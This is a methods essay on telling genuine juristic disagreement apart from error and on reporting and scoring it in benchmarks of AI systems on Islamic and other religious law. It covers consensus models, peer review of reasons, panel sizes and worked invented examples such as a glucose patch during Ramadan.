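Suppose five Hanafi jurists rule on whether touching one's wife breaks ablution. Four say no, as their school teaches. The fifth says yes, and says so again when researchers ask him two months later. He may have pictured very intimate contact, which early Hanafis did think breaks ablution. He may have confused his school's position with the Shafi'i one years ago and never noticed. Or he may know the Hanafi position but find the Shafi'i evidence stronger. Any of these would explain why he gave the same answer twice, so a retest can't show which is true.

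### Disagreement that is only about words

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) cites a distinction between verbal disagreement, where people use terms differently, and legitimate disagreement, where experts interpret the same evidence differently. Researchers should remove verbal disagreements first, because they are easy to detect and show nothing about the law.

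Jurists can answer a question differently because their schools define legal terms differently, even when they agree on what a person should do. Hanafis call a duty *fard* if it rests on certain proof and *wajib* if it rests on probable proof. They therefore call the charity due at the end of Ramadan *wajib*, while Shafi'is call it *fard*. A Hanafi and a Shafi'i asked to classify this charity would choose different answers, though both tell any Muslim who can afford it to pay.

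Jurists can also use the same word and still disagree in substance. Both jurists might write that reciting the Fatiha, the opening chapter of the Qur'an, is *wajib* in prayer. But if a worshipper forgets it and recites another passage, the Hanafi lets him repair the prayer with two extra prostrations at the end, while the Shafi'i says this unit of the prayer doesn't count. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring instructions didn't allow for such differences in terminology, which they say are a challenge even for human scholars.

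A questionnaire can avoid both problems by asking about consequences, such as whether a person who omits the act sins, whether the prayer is valid without it, and whether he has to repeat anything.

Raters may also disagree because they read the question differently. To check for this, before seeing anyone else's answer, each rater can write down the facts he assumed. If, on a question about physical contact, one rater assumed a handshake and another a caress, the researcher writes a separate question for each case and asks both raters again.

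Researchers need to clarify the questions on which raters agreed as well as the disputed ones. If they clarify only the disputed ones, measured agreement can only rise, because nobody looks for raters who gave the same answer but understood the question differently. New cases will probably start with more disputed questions, so this bias would raise their agreement more and hide part of any decline from settled rulings to new cases. A study should report agreement before and after clarification.

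### Asking colleagues to judge the reason

Once everyone understands the question the same way, each rater can give a reason and a source for his answer. Colleagues can then judge whether the reason is admissible under the school's method, and they may accept it even if they reject the ruling.

No study seems to have done this with jurists, but Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did it with text labelling in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators, master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, read 500 short texts, each paired with a statement. They decided whether the text supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label they chose. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

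According to one text, a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. Annotators compared this with the statement that inserts can cost as much as $5. Two chose "neither" because the text gives only the lowest price, and everyone accepted this reason. Another chose "contradiction" because 5 or 6 cents isn't $5. Two colleagues accepted that reason, but the annotator who gave it rejected it in the second round.

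| | All answers | Author still accepts the reason | Most colleagues accept the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with a reason | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels per text, on average | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Some of the variation was therefore error, and some remained after both checks. But the rise in alpha is partly automatic, because colleagues tend to reject unusual answers, and removing those answers raises agreement whether or not they were wrong.

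Weber-Genzel et al. counted a label as an error only if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own reason, which made 129 of the 878 distinct labels errors. Other annotators' opinions predicted these errors fairly well. Among the 100 labels with the fewest approvals from other annotators, 47 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. For each of the other 53, at least one annotator who had chosen the label still accepted their own reason.

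It makes sense to judge a jurist's dissenting answer both by whether he stands by it and by whether his colleagues accept his argument, because neither standard is enough alone. A mufti who has misremembered a saying of the Prophet will still stand by his answer. A mufti's colleagues might reject a sound argument because they dislike its conclusion.

| | Colleagues find the reason admissible | Colleagues find it inadmissible |
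|---|---|---|
| Author stands by it | Genuine disagreement | Contested |
| Author withdraws it | Change of mind | Mistake |

The form that colleagues fill in should break admissibility into smaller questions. Does the cited text exist, and does it say what the author claims? Does the school accept this kind of evidence? Does the ruling follow by a kind of reasoning that the school's jurists use? The form should ask separately whether the colleague would rule the same way, so that researchers can see whether colleagues approve only the reasons that support their own ruling.

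In the example above, the fifth Hanafi might write "our school holds that any touch breaks ablution". His colleagues can refute that with a Hanafi manual. If he instead writes that he follows al-Shafi'i on this point because the Qur'anic verb means physical contact, they may disagree about whether a Hanafi is free to do so. The instructions should therefore state whether raters answer for their school or for themselves.

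### How much depends on who does the checking

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the VariErr judgements in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* to find out what made people approve a colleague's reason. Who was judging the reason mattered more than anything else, including the text itself, while who had written it hardly mattered.

By their estimates, a typical judge approves a typical reason about 90% of the time. A judge one standard deviation stricter approves about 76%, and one equally more lenient approves about 97%. These figures are rough because they had only four judges. A strict mufti could therefore make many genuine disagreements look like mistakes. At least three people should check each reason, and every checker should see reasons from all levels of settledness.

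Researchers can also test the checkers by including reasons they already know to be legitimate or defective. Some could be real minority arguments from the school's own manuals, with the jurist's name removed, and others could contain a defect such as an invented citation. Checkers who reject the real arguments are probably judging the ruling instead of the reason. If they accept an invented citation, they aren't looking up sources.

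Chew and colleagues also tested whether the annotators behaved as if each text had one right answer. An ambiguous text raised the odds of departing from the majority label about ninefold, but lowered by about a third the odds that annotators would reject their own answer. People who departed from the majority on ambiguous texts mostly still thought they had been right. Certain pairs of annotators also approved each other's reasons more or less often than expected from their general strictness.

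Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators worked from different but stable interpretations. They add that such patterns don't prove that several answers are valid. Two people may agree because they share a bad shortcut or learned from the same examples, and a disagreement may be between specialists and novices. This applies to religious law too, since students of one teacher can inherit his mistakes.

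### What discussion can and cannot settle

Letting the raters argue is another way to expose a mistake. Schaekermann and colleagues recruited 316 online workers and gave them two tasks. One was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic. The other, which had written definitions, was to decide whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place. The researchers then put workers into groups of three, each with one dissenter. The groups discussed the case in writing, in two rounds an hour apart. Afterwards each member privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if all members chose the same label.

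The reasons workers gave for disagreeing helped predict the outcome. If every member of a group blamed personal taste, the odds of resolving the case were almost 90% lower than if none did. Vague definitions and contradictory evidence each lowered the odds by about three-quarters. Groups that did reach agreement were more likely to be right if they had blamed missing context, and less likely if they thought the case needed more expertise than they had.

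Discussion also improved accuracy on the sentences with a known answer. Workers who reconsidered their answers alone, or who saw others' votes without discussing them, did not detectably improve, but these comparison groups had only about 25 workers each.

Jurists could use nearly the same procedure. If a dispute disappears once someone points to a line in the manual, it was probably a mistake. If it survives two rounds and the participants call it irresolvable, it may be genuine, though stubbornness can produce the same result. Several separate groups should discuss each case, as in this experiment. If one group of muftis unanimously permits an act and another unanimously forbids it, the question is still unsettled, even though each group agrees internally.

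The main danger is that dissenters will conform to the majority. Schaekermann and colleagues report that groups split two to one ended up with the original majority view about half the time, and they take this as evidence that their design discouraged groupthink. But the other half includes groups that stayed divided as well as groups that the dissenter won over, so the result is compatible with considerable pressure on dissenters.

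The workers were also strangers without ranks, known to each other by pseudonyms such as "Joyful Joliot". A panel of muftis may include a famous scholar and two of his former students, who may be reluctant to contradict him. In the Mishnah, the earliest rabbinic law code, judges in capital cases give their opinions starting with the most junior. The Talmud explains that a junior judge should not have to contradict a senior one who has already spoken.

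A study can collect private answers before and after discussion and hide the participants' names. Jurists may still recognise a colleague's style, so an assistant could paraphrase the arguments. Researchers could also show names to half of the groups, chosen at random. If junior jurists move towards senior jurists' answers more often in those groups, rank is influencing their answers.

Many jurists hold that a less learned person should follow a more learned one, so a junior mufti who changes his answer to match a more learned colleague's may be applying a rule he believes in. The form should let him say whether an argument persuaded him or he is deferring, because if he is deferring, the panel has gained no independent opinion.

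### Two kinds of statistical model

Asking experts for their reasons takes a lot of their time. Instead, many researchers who collect ratings use a statistical model to decide whom to trust. The choice of model can affect whether a minority school looks like a group of experts or a group of bad raters.

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method assumes that every item has one true answer and that raters make their errors independently of one another. A computer first guesses the true answers, usually from the majority vote. It estimates each rater's error rate by comparing the rater's answers with those guesses, then recalculates the true answers with more weight on the raters who seem accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

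Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed cultural consensus theory in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for anthropologists who don't know the right answers to their questions or how much each informant knows. Like Dawid and Skene's method, theirs estimates both together, but it also uses the pattern of agreement to check whether a single set of right answers is plausible.

For yes-or-no questions, suppose that rater i knows the answer with probability Dᵢ and otherwise guesses, and that the same holds for rater j. Their expected agreement is

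a = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/2

so 2a − 1 = DᵢDⱼ. If one key fits everyone, each rater's single number D should explain his agreement with every other rater.

The researcher puts the values of 2a − 1 for all pairs into a table and calculates its eigenvalues, which roughly show how much of the agreement each pattern accounts for. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* gives the usual rule that the group probably has more than one "correct" set of answers if the first eigenvalue is less than three times the second. *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* adds a second check that every rater should have a positive loading on the first pattern, meaning that everyone's answers broadly follow it.

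### A minority school that looks like two people guessing

A hypothetical panel of five Hanafis and two Shafi'is answers 20 yes-or-no questions. The schools agree on ten questions and disagree on ten, and each jurist follows his school without error. In a second version of the panel, two people who answer by tossing coins replace the two Shafi'is.

| | Two Shafi'is | Two people tossing coins |
|---|---|---|
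| Agreement with the Hanafis | 10 of 20 | About 10 of 20 |
| Agreement with each other | 20 of 20 | About 10 of 20 |
| Dawid–Skene error rate | 50% | About 50% |
| Two largest eigenvalues | 5 and 2 | About 5 and 1 |

Dawid and Skene's method treats the Hanafi answers as correct because the Hanafis are the majority. The two Shafi'is then appear to be wrong half the time. A rater who is wrong half the time on yes-or-no questions provides no information, so the method gives these careful jurists' answers no weight, just as it would if they had tossed coins.

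But the two Shafi'is agree with each other on everything, which two coin-tossers wouldn't. Dawid and Skene's model can't account for this agreement because it assumes independent errors, but cultural consensus theory uses it as evidence. With the Shafi'is on the panel, the ratio of the eigenvalues is 2.5, which is below the threshold of three and suggests two answer keys. Replacing them with coin-tossers raises the ratio to about 5, which suggests one key and two people who don't know it.

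The usual checks can still miss a minority school. If the two schools agreed on 14 of the 20 questions instead of ten, the eigenvalues would be about 5.5 and 1.5, a ratio of 3.6, and every jurist would have a positive loading. A researcher would then accept a single answer key, and the two Shafi'is would merely appear to know less.

The two Shafi'is can be identified because they agree with each other more than a single answer key predicts. If the Hanafi key were the only one, they should agree on about 58% of questions, but they agree on all of them. *What makes partnerships work?*, a study of why people think partnerships succeed, includes a similar test. The researchers subtracted the predicted agreement from the observed agreement, and the remainder still correlated strongly (0.75) with the original pattern of agreement. They concluded that the group had an overall consensus but that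 its subgroups might also differ in their beliefs.

Later models allow for several answer keys from the start. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) sorts people into subgroups that each have their own answers on an ordered scale, which would suit the scale from obligatory to forbidden. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a similar model for continuous scales. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies consensus theory to AI language models. It calculates the shared answer as an average that gives more weight to respondents with higher competence scores, a method that works for attitudes on a scale but not for rulings.

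A researcher who studies jurists usually knows their schools, so it is simpler to fit a separate model to each school. The models with several keys are more useful on new cases, where jurists may not divide by school. For example, jurists who trust hospital tests for brain death might form one group and those who don't another, with members of every school in both.

None of these models provides a way to identify a lone dissenter. If the panel had only one Shafi'i, his answers would look the same as random guesses, and only a retest and his reasons could show otherwise. The models also provide no way to distinguish a shared argument from a shared mistake. Because they treat people's answers as independent, six muftis who repeat one council's ruling will look like strong evidence of a common answer key.

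### Can two opposite rulings both be correct?

Dawid and Skene assume that there is one true answer, which resembles one side of an old dispute in Islamic legal theory. The dispute is about whether one of two qualified jurists is wrong when both do their best and reach opposite rulings.

One group of theorists held that God has a ruling on every case, which a jurist either finds or misses. They relied on a well-known saying of the Prophet, that a judge who strives and is right receives two rewards, while one who strives and errs receives one. They inferred from this that jurists can err. But Atif and colleagues note that the saying also means a jurist who makes a sincere effort earns a reward even when he errs.

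The other group, which included the theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111), held that every qualified jurist is correct. They argued that where no decisive text exists, there is no single ruling for the jurist to find, and his duty is to follow what seems most probable to him. They took the error mentioned in the saying to be a mistake about facts, as when a judge awards property to the wrong person because witnesses lied.

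Both groups used the example of travellers who can't tell the direction of Mecca in the dark. Each should pray in the direction that seems most likely to him, and his prayer is valid. The first group pointed out that Mecca still lies in only one direction. The second replied that God asked the travellers only to do their best to face it.

In Judaism the best-known text on this question is a story in the Talmud. The Houses of Shammai and Hillel argued for three years, each claiming that the law followed its view. Then a heavenly voice announced that "these and those are the words of the living God", but that the law follows the House of Hillel.

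Rashi limited the saying to disagreements about what the law should be, in which each rabbi gives his own reasoning. Neither statement is false, he wrote, because one reason may apply in some circumstances and the other in others. But when two rabbis disagree about what an earlier authority said, one of them is stating something false.

A study of experts doesn't need to settle this dispute. Both Islamic camps agreed that a qualified jurist who reasons properly has done his duty, provided the question is open, meaning that it has no decisive proof. Researchers can therefore call a dissent legitimate without calling it true. But they shouldn't call Dawid and Skene's figure a jurist's "error rate" on open questions. Al-Ghazali would deny that such errors exist, and his opponents, who thought that only one jurist is right, would deny that a vote of seven panellists identifies him.

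### Who decides which reasons are admissible?

One objection to all these checks is that insiders run them. Colleagues from a school decide what counts as a proper argument in that school, so a dominant group can define its critics' arguments as mistakes. The problem is worse in new cases, because the jurists often disagree about which methods are allowed.

In 2006, a majority of the Conservative committee classified Gordon Tucker's paper on homosexuality as legislation. The members who judged whether his argument was admissible legal reasoning were also about to vote on his conclusion. A check by colleagues on that panel would have recorded his position as inadmissible, but he and his supporters would have said that admissibility was the point in dispute.

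Older disputes can follow the same pattern. In *bay' al-'inah*, a customer sells an asset to a bank for cash and immediately buys it back at a higher price on credit. Malaysian banks have used this arrangement widely, and its defenders cite a Shafi'i argument that jurists should judge each sale by its outward form. Most jurists in the Gulf states consider the arrangement a loan with interest. To a jurist who thinks the parties' purpose decides the matter, those who argue from form are refusing to look at the problem, rather than giving a weak reason for permission.

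Abdul Khir, Laldin and Syafril, in *Bridging Juristic Divides* (2026), compared banking fatwas from Malaysia and the Gulf and found that the differences came from interpretive approach, priorities and the regulatory setting, not from a lack of legal reasoning on either side. They regard scholars' polemical dismissals of one another as a breach of the ethics of disagreement that has no standing as a legal principle. If they are right, a checker who writes "this isn't real jurisprudence" has given no reason to call the answer a mistake. But all three work in the field they describe, and a Gulf jurist who rejects *bay' al-'inah* outright might say that calling the dispute legitimate already takes a side.

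The objection applies less to some checks than to others. Anyone who reads Arabic can check whether a quotation appears in the cited book, a mathematician can check the shares in an inheritance, and a doctor can say whether a ruling describes a ventilator incorrectly. These checks will catch a jurist who misremembered a text, whatever his colleagues think of him.

For the rest, researchers can choose checkers from more than one camp and report each camp's verdicts separately. Suppose jurists give 40 minority rulings on new cases. Checkers from the jurists' own schools accept the reasoning in 30 of them, and checkers from other schools accept it in 16. A study would then call either 75% or 40% of the dissents legitimate, depending on which group it used. The evidence for legitimacy is most convincing when a checker who would rule the other way still accepts the reasoning, since he gains nothing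 by it.

The planted arguments also help test whether checkers apply their own school's method to everyone. Hanafi checkers are doing so if they accept unfamiliar minority arguments from Hanafi manuals but reject equally old ones from Shafi'i manuals. That is reasonable if the task is to judge whether a Hanafi may make an argument, but not if it is to judge whether any jurist could.

These measures show the boundary but don't settle where it should lie. Checkers will probably agree less about admissibility as precedents run out, because a manual can show that a school has accepted an argument before but is much less help with a new one. The "contested" cell of the table may then be the largest at level 5. Researchers should leave those answers there, because moving them to "mistake" would make experts on new cases look careless, and moving them to "genuine disagreement" would count every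 error an expert stands by as a legal opinion.

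## How should disagreement be reported instead of averaged?

After researchers remove mistakes, an item may still have several defensible rulings. They usually then reduce these rulings to a single number or label, which on a legal question can produce an answer that no jurist gave.

### Why a mean or a majority label misleads

Suppose ten jurists rate an act on the traditional scale, coded as forbidden (1), disliked (2), permitted (3), recommended (4) and obligatory (5). Five answer "obligatory" and five answer "forbidden". The mean is 3, which would mean that a believer may do the act or not as he likes, and all ten jurists reject that. A panel whose members all answered "permitted" would have the same mean. The median is no safer, because an eleventh jurist would move it to 5 or 1 depending on which side he took.

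A majority label at least matches a ruling that somebody holds, but it omits the minority view. Votes of 11–9 and 20–0 both become "permitted". In the 11–9 case, an AI system that gives the minority answer scores zero, the same as one that makes up a ruling. If developers use the label as a training reward, the system learns to state the majority view as if nobody disputed it.

Majority labels can also produce a combined position that no school holds. Suppose three schools answer three yes-or-no questions. The first answers yes, yes, no; the second yes, no, yes; and the third no, yes, yes. The majority answer to each question is yes, but no school answers yes to all three. Muslim jurists call the mixing of schools' rulings *talfiq*, and many forbid it when no school would accept the result.

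### A report for one item

The alternative to averaging is to publish what the panel said, with enough detail for readers to judge it. The case and all the answers below are invented.

*A healthy adult puts on a skin patch before dawn in Ramadan. During the day it releases enough glucose into his blood to keep him from feeling hungry. Is that day's fast valid?*

| School | Fast valid | Fast broken | No ruling yet |
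|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Maliki | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Shafi'i | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Hanbali | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 9 (45%) | 8 (40%) | 3 (15%) |

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Settledness | Level 4 (distance 1, dispute 2). Both coders agreed. |
| Dates | Coders used texts published by 1 March 2026. Jurists answered in April 2026. |
| Reasons for "valid" | Nothing enters through an open passage such as the mouth (7 jurists). The patch is like an ointment (2). |
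| Reasons for "broken" | The patch feeds him, as a nutrient drip does (6). It defeats the purpose of fasting (2). |
| Check of the reasons | Colleagues who ruled the other way accepted 7 of the 9 reasons for "valid" and 6 of the 8 for "broken". |
| Retest after eight weeks | 17 of 20 gave the same answer. Two moved from "no ruling yet" to "broken", and one from "valid" to "no ruling yet". |
| Abstentions | Three said they needed medical advice first. Nobody skipped the question. |
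| Raters | 20 practising muftis from 11 countries, out of 31 invited. Four relied on an earlier council ruling about drips. |
| Pairs that agree | 35% |

Fewer than half the panel gave the most common answer here, so there is no majority label. The reasons are useful because they predict what would change the rulings. Most jurists who said "broken" would presumably allow a patch that releases only a painkiller, since it provides no nourishment.

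The rows for single schools need to be read with care. Four of five Shafi'is said "valid", but with so few people the true share among Shafi'i muftis could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%, so their answers don't establish a Shafi'i position.

Researchers can use averages to summarize a whole test, as long as they average agreement and not rulings. They could report the mean share of pairs of experts who agree at each level of settledness, and the number of items on which the panel held one position, two, or more. Full reports for each item can go in a data file.

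### What existing tests do with disputed questions

None of the tests of AI systems on religious questions described here includes a report like this, but their designers have had to decide what to do when experts differ. Abdelaal and colleagues write that the differences between the schools' rulings are legitimate and that single-answer tests cannot capture them.

The simplest remedy is to store one answer per school, as Atif and colleagues did for FiqhQA. This works for old disputes between schools, but not for disputes within a school or new cases on which no school has a position.

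Gaben and colleagues tied disputed questions in IslamicTurathBench to a named source, author or school. They also gave 32 of the 772 open questions answered from memory a list of up to eight acceptable answers, and set the minimum number a response must include to count as complete. For some questions any one answer is enough, while others require, for example, three. These 32 questions may not all involve a dispute, since such a list suits "name three conditions of a valid sale" as well as a choice between rival rulings.

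Lists of accepted answers are hard to get right. Of the 112 questions corrected in the audit, 58 were open questions answered from memory. Reviewers changed the scoring rule on 58 items, revising either the list of accepted answers or the number of answers required.

Elbadry and colleagues say that on disputed questions in SAHM, the reference answers present the valid alternatives and the scoring rubric accepts any legitimate ruling. But under the rubric they print, the AI judge compares each answer with the reference, gives up to 4 of 10 points for stating the same central ruling, and flags answers that contradict it. The rubric has no instruction to credit a ruling that the reference leaves out, so a legitimate alternative may lose points unless the mufti who wrote the original fatwa mentioned it. In the multiple-choice version, each question has a single correct letter, so the policy of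 accepting any legitimate ruling can't apply.

Elbadry and colleagues checked whether this had caused unfair marks. Two annotators reviewed 500 answers from across the test that had been marked wrong, and found clear failures, such as wrong rulings and invented evidence, rather than legitimate alternatives. But the annotators used the same references as the AI judge, so they may have overlooked a valid ruling for the same reason it did.

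| Test | Treatment of a disputed question | What the score can't show |
|---|---|---|
| FiqhQA | One reference answer per school | Disputes within a school |
| IslamicTurathBench | The question names a source, author or school, or has a list of acceptable answers | What an AI system says when the user names no school |
| SAHM, open questions | Any legitimate ruling counts, if the reference includes it | Positions that the mufti didn't mention |
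| FaithfulBench, Protestant questions | Left out | How an AI system handles any dispute |
| FaithfulBench, Jewish questions | Refer the person to his or her own rabbi | Whether the system knows the rival positions |

### Seven Protestant traditions, one AI writer

The last two rows come from *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026), which tests the advice AI systems give to religious people with a practical dilemma. AI judges score the advice from −1 (against the person's own tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion in that tradition would say). The test covers seven religious traditions and a secular comparison.

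Protestants were the hardest to include because they share a Bible but have no common standard for reading it. Kadous and colleagues first wrote 100 dilemmas for six denominational families and gave the AI systems one guide to Protestant advice. The average score was +0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas but only +0.32 on Methodist ones. They concluded that the test was measuring which denomination the guide resembled and stopped using it. A single reference answer for a divided tradition failed in practice much as it does in the arithmetic above.

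To measure the disagreement directly, they then wrote 50 ordinary pastoral questions and had each one answered seven times, once from the authoritative texts of each tradition: Lutheran, Reformed, Anglican, Baptist, Methodist, Pentecostal and Anabaptist. Coders compared the seven answers without knowing which tradition each came from.

| Comparison of the seven answers | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
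| Same concrete advice | 39 | 78% |
| Same advice with a different emphasis | 3 | 6% |
| Different advice | 8 | 16% |

The differences were mainly about the use of force, oaths, and rules about the body, the calendar, money and the household. The final test uses 36 of the 39 questions with the same advice. Kadous and colleagues dropped one because none of the seven traditions addresses it, and two because mainline and evangelical Protestants disagree about them.

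The 78% agreement between religious traditions comes from answers that models from one AI family both wrote and coded. No pastor or theologian answered the questions. Kadous and colleagues disclose this and call the result a partial answer. They also found that AI systems use the same secular counselling style when they don't know a user's faith. If some of that style got into all seven sets of answers, the advice would look more alike than advice from seven real pastors. Restricting each answer to one tradition's texts should reduce this problem, but measuring by how much would require human answers.

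The sample is also small. If the 50 questions were a random selection of pastoral questions, the true share with identical advice could be from about 65% to 87%. This measure is also stricter than the pair agreement used elsewhere, because one dissenting tradition makes a question count as divided. If we count differences of emphasis as agreement, between 84% and 95% of pairs of traditions agreed, depending on how the traditions split on the eight divided questions.

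Kadous and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out divided questions has a drawback. The Protestant score is an upper bound on how well an AI system serves any particular Protestant, because it excludes the questions on which a system could give a Baptist the Anglican answer. A study of settledness can't leave out divided questions, because they are the items it most needs.

### How many votes make a position acceptable?

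A test that accepts several answers needs a rule for which ones qualify. On the Rabbinical Assembly's law committee, for example, six of the 25 voting rabbis can make a paper an official position.

A panel of jurists could use the same threshold. Six of 25 is 24%, which means five jurists on the 20-person panel above. "Valid" and "broken" both meet the threshold, so both are acceptable answers. A third ruling with two supporters would still be reported, but it wouldn't count as acceptable. "No ruling yet" isn't a ruling, so it doesn't count as an acceptable answer however many jurists choose it.

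Any such threshold leaves borderline cases to chance. Suppose researchers draw 25 jurists at random and accept any position with at least six supporters. A position that 40% of all jurists hold would qualify 97% of the time, and one that 10% hold only 3% of the time. But a position that 20% hold would qualify on 38% of panels. Researchers should therefore fix the threshold before they see the answers and report how the results change with a lower one. They should also require that colleagues find at least one reason for a position admissible, because a popular mistake can easily attract six supporters.

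### Scoring an AI answer

Given a set of acceptable positions, an answer scores 1 if its ruling is in the set and 0 if it isn't.

Scoring against the answer distribution takes a little more work. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of jurists who hold each position, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the shares that the AI system reports. Then

score = 1 − (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …) / 2

The sum in brackets is the Manhattan distance. The score is 1 if the system reports the shares exactly and 0 if it assigns all the weight to positions that no jurist holds. If the system gives only one ruling, its score equals the share of jurists who agree with that ruling.

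The table applies three methods to the glucose patch, where the jurists' shares are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15.

| AI answer | Most common answer as the only key | Acceptable set | Answer distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The fast is valid." | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| "The fast is broken." | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| "Half of jurists say valid and half say broken." | Unclear | 1 | 0.85 |
| "Nine in ten jurists say valid and the rest say broken." | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
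| "Jurists can't give a ruling yet." | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

Scoring against the acceptable set gives full marks for any defensible ruling, which is fair to a system that follows one school. But it also gives full marks to the fourth answer, which badly misstates how jurists disagree. A system that always gave the most lenient position would score as well as one that could set out the arguments.

The distribution score rewards knowledge of the disagreement, but no plain ruling can score above 0.45 here, however well the system argues for it. The score also depends on who was recruited, since a panel that was half Shafi'i would have produced a different target for the same law.

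Estimating the system's shares by asking the same question many times and counting its answers creates a worse problem. A system that replied "valid" to 45% of users, "broken" to 40% and "no ruling yet" to the rest would get a perfect score, but two brothers wearing the same patch could receive opposite rulings by chance. Researchers should instead take the shares from a single answer, for example by asking the system how many of 20 muftis would hold each position.

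Keeping the two scores separate therefore makes sense. The acceptable set can test whether a system's ruling is defensible, and the distribution can test whether the system describes the disagreement correctly. If the user names a school, the comparison should use that school's row. For a Shafi'i user, "valid" would score 0.80 instead of 0.45.

Researchers in language technology have also recently begun to preserve disagreement. *Learning with Disagreements* is a series of competitions in which teams build systems that predict how people will label texts. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the third edition stopped scoring systems against a single correct label. In one of its two tasks, systems predict the distribution of labels, which is compared with the actual distribution using measures that include the Manhattan distance. In the other, they predict how each rater answered.

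*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models given examples in the prompt could predict individual raters' labels, and that combining these predictions gave competitive estimates of the whole distribution. In religious law, a system could similarly predict what a Maliki mufti with a known record would say about the patch. That could be a good test of whether the system understands a school's method, but the prediction isn't a ruling. If researchers used such predictions in place of missing panel members, they would be scoring AI systems against other AI systems.

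### How small panels lose minority views

Every method above depends on whether the panel includes the people who hold each view. If a share s of all qualified jurists hold a position, a random panel of n jurists misses it completely with probability

(1 − s)ⁿ

| Jurists on the panel | Misses a view that 20% hold | Misses a view that 10% hold | Misses a view that 5% hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 86% |
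| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 14 | 4% | 23% | 49% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 36% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 4% | 21% |

Three professors answered questions from IslamicTurathBench. If one expert in five holds a view, a panel of that size would miss it about half the time, while a panel of fourteen jurists would miss it about 4% of the time.

One supporter may not be enough, though, because a lone dissenter is hard to tell from someone who made a mistake. A panel of 14 jurists has a 20% chance of including fewer than two who hold the view. Reducing that chance below 5% takes a panel of 22.

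Recruiting by school is more efficient when the minority view is concentrated in one school. If the 20% all come from one school that trains a quarter of all jurists, four in five of its members hold the view. Eight jurists, two from each of the four schools, would then miss it 4% of the time, about as often as 14 jurists chosen at random. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) used a similar design to study how people interpret policies, with 30 people rating each policy, split evenly among Republicans, Independents and Democrats. Because the schools differ greatly in size, a sample with equal numbers from each no longer describes jurists in general in its total row, so the rows for single schools matter more.

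The same paper also used language models as raters and tested how few raters and cases it needed. Ten of the 30 raters and half of the 20 cases were enough to rank the policies by ambiguity in nearly the same order as the full set (a correlation of 0.87). A small panel may therefore find the most disputed questions but miss some positions on them. When one in five jurists holds a view, a panel of ten would still miss it on 11% of questions.

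Scores against a distribution are even noisier. If the true shares on the glucose patch were exactly 45%, 40% and 15%, an AI system that knew them would average only 0.88 against a fresh panel of 20 and 0.67 against a panel of three, because each panel differs from the whole profession by chance. Pandita and colleagues found a similar need for more raters in simulated comparisons of AI models. When they accounted for how each rater behaves across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset, for a measure based on average error, and from 9 to 20 in another.

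Few researchers can afford to hire 100 muftis, or even 22. To find positions that a smaller panel misses, they can ask each jurist which other positions qualified colleagues hold, and search published fatwas. The report should list these positions separately, without a percentage, because nobody on the panel defended them.

### When a believer needs one answer

If a man who wore the patch asks whether he has to fast another day, telling him that nine of twenty muftis say no doesn't answer his question.

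An AI system can account for a disagreement and still give one person a single ruling. It can prompt the user for the school or mufti they follow, give the corresponding ruling, and briefly mention that others differ. Religious institutions already work this way. The Conservative committee may approve rival papers, and the local rabbi then decides for the congregation. The Jewish questions in FaithfulBench likewise leave real disputes to the person's own rabbi.

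Asking who the user is may help. Kadous and colleagues found that one line identifying the user as a practising Muslim raised the average score on the Sunni dilemmas from −0.05 to +0.45. This is only indirect support for asking, because they didn't test the effect of naming a school and used AI models as judges.

Sometimes one course of action satisfies everyone. The man can fast an extra day, which no jurist on the panel would forbid, and jurists often recommend this kind of caution when opinions differ. Caution doesn't resolve the brain-death example, where either the son inherits from the father or the father from the son. Any caution on behalf of one family member disadvantages another, so a court has to choose.

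Referral can also be a way to avoid giving help. One Catholic dilemma in FaithfulBench concerns a dying father whose children are considering assisted death. Under the judging instructions, an answer that only states the Church's prohibition and recommends a priest deserves 0 at best, because it offers neither palliative care nor company. A system that sends the man with the patch to a mufti should also explain what muftis disagree about and which facts to bring, such as how much glucose the patch releases.

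The objection to listing every position is strongest for a user who has no mufti and follows no school. He may pick the easiest position on each question, a habit jurists have long criticised. Developers could choose a default authority for such users, but they should then name it and explain why they chose it, because they have made a religious decision on the user's behalf.

### When reporting a view makes an error look respectable

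Publishing every answer could also make mistakes look like legitimate opinions. If one mufti in twenty relies on a saying of the Prophet that doesn't exist, a careless summary might report that scholars differ.

The item report gives the number of jurists who support each answer, because "19 to 1" is harder to misread than "some scholars disagree". In a bare list of acceptable answers, a view with five supporters looks the same as one with fifteen. The report can also list, under a separate heading, answers that jurists withdrew or that rest on a false citation. Researchers need this list to know how often experts make mistakes, but these answers shouldn't count as positions or enter the acceptable set.

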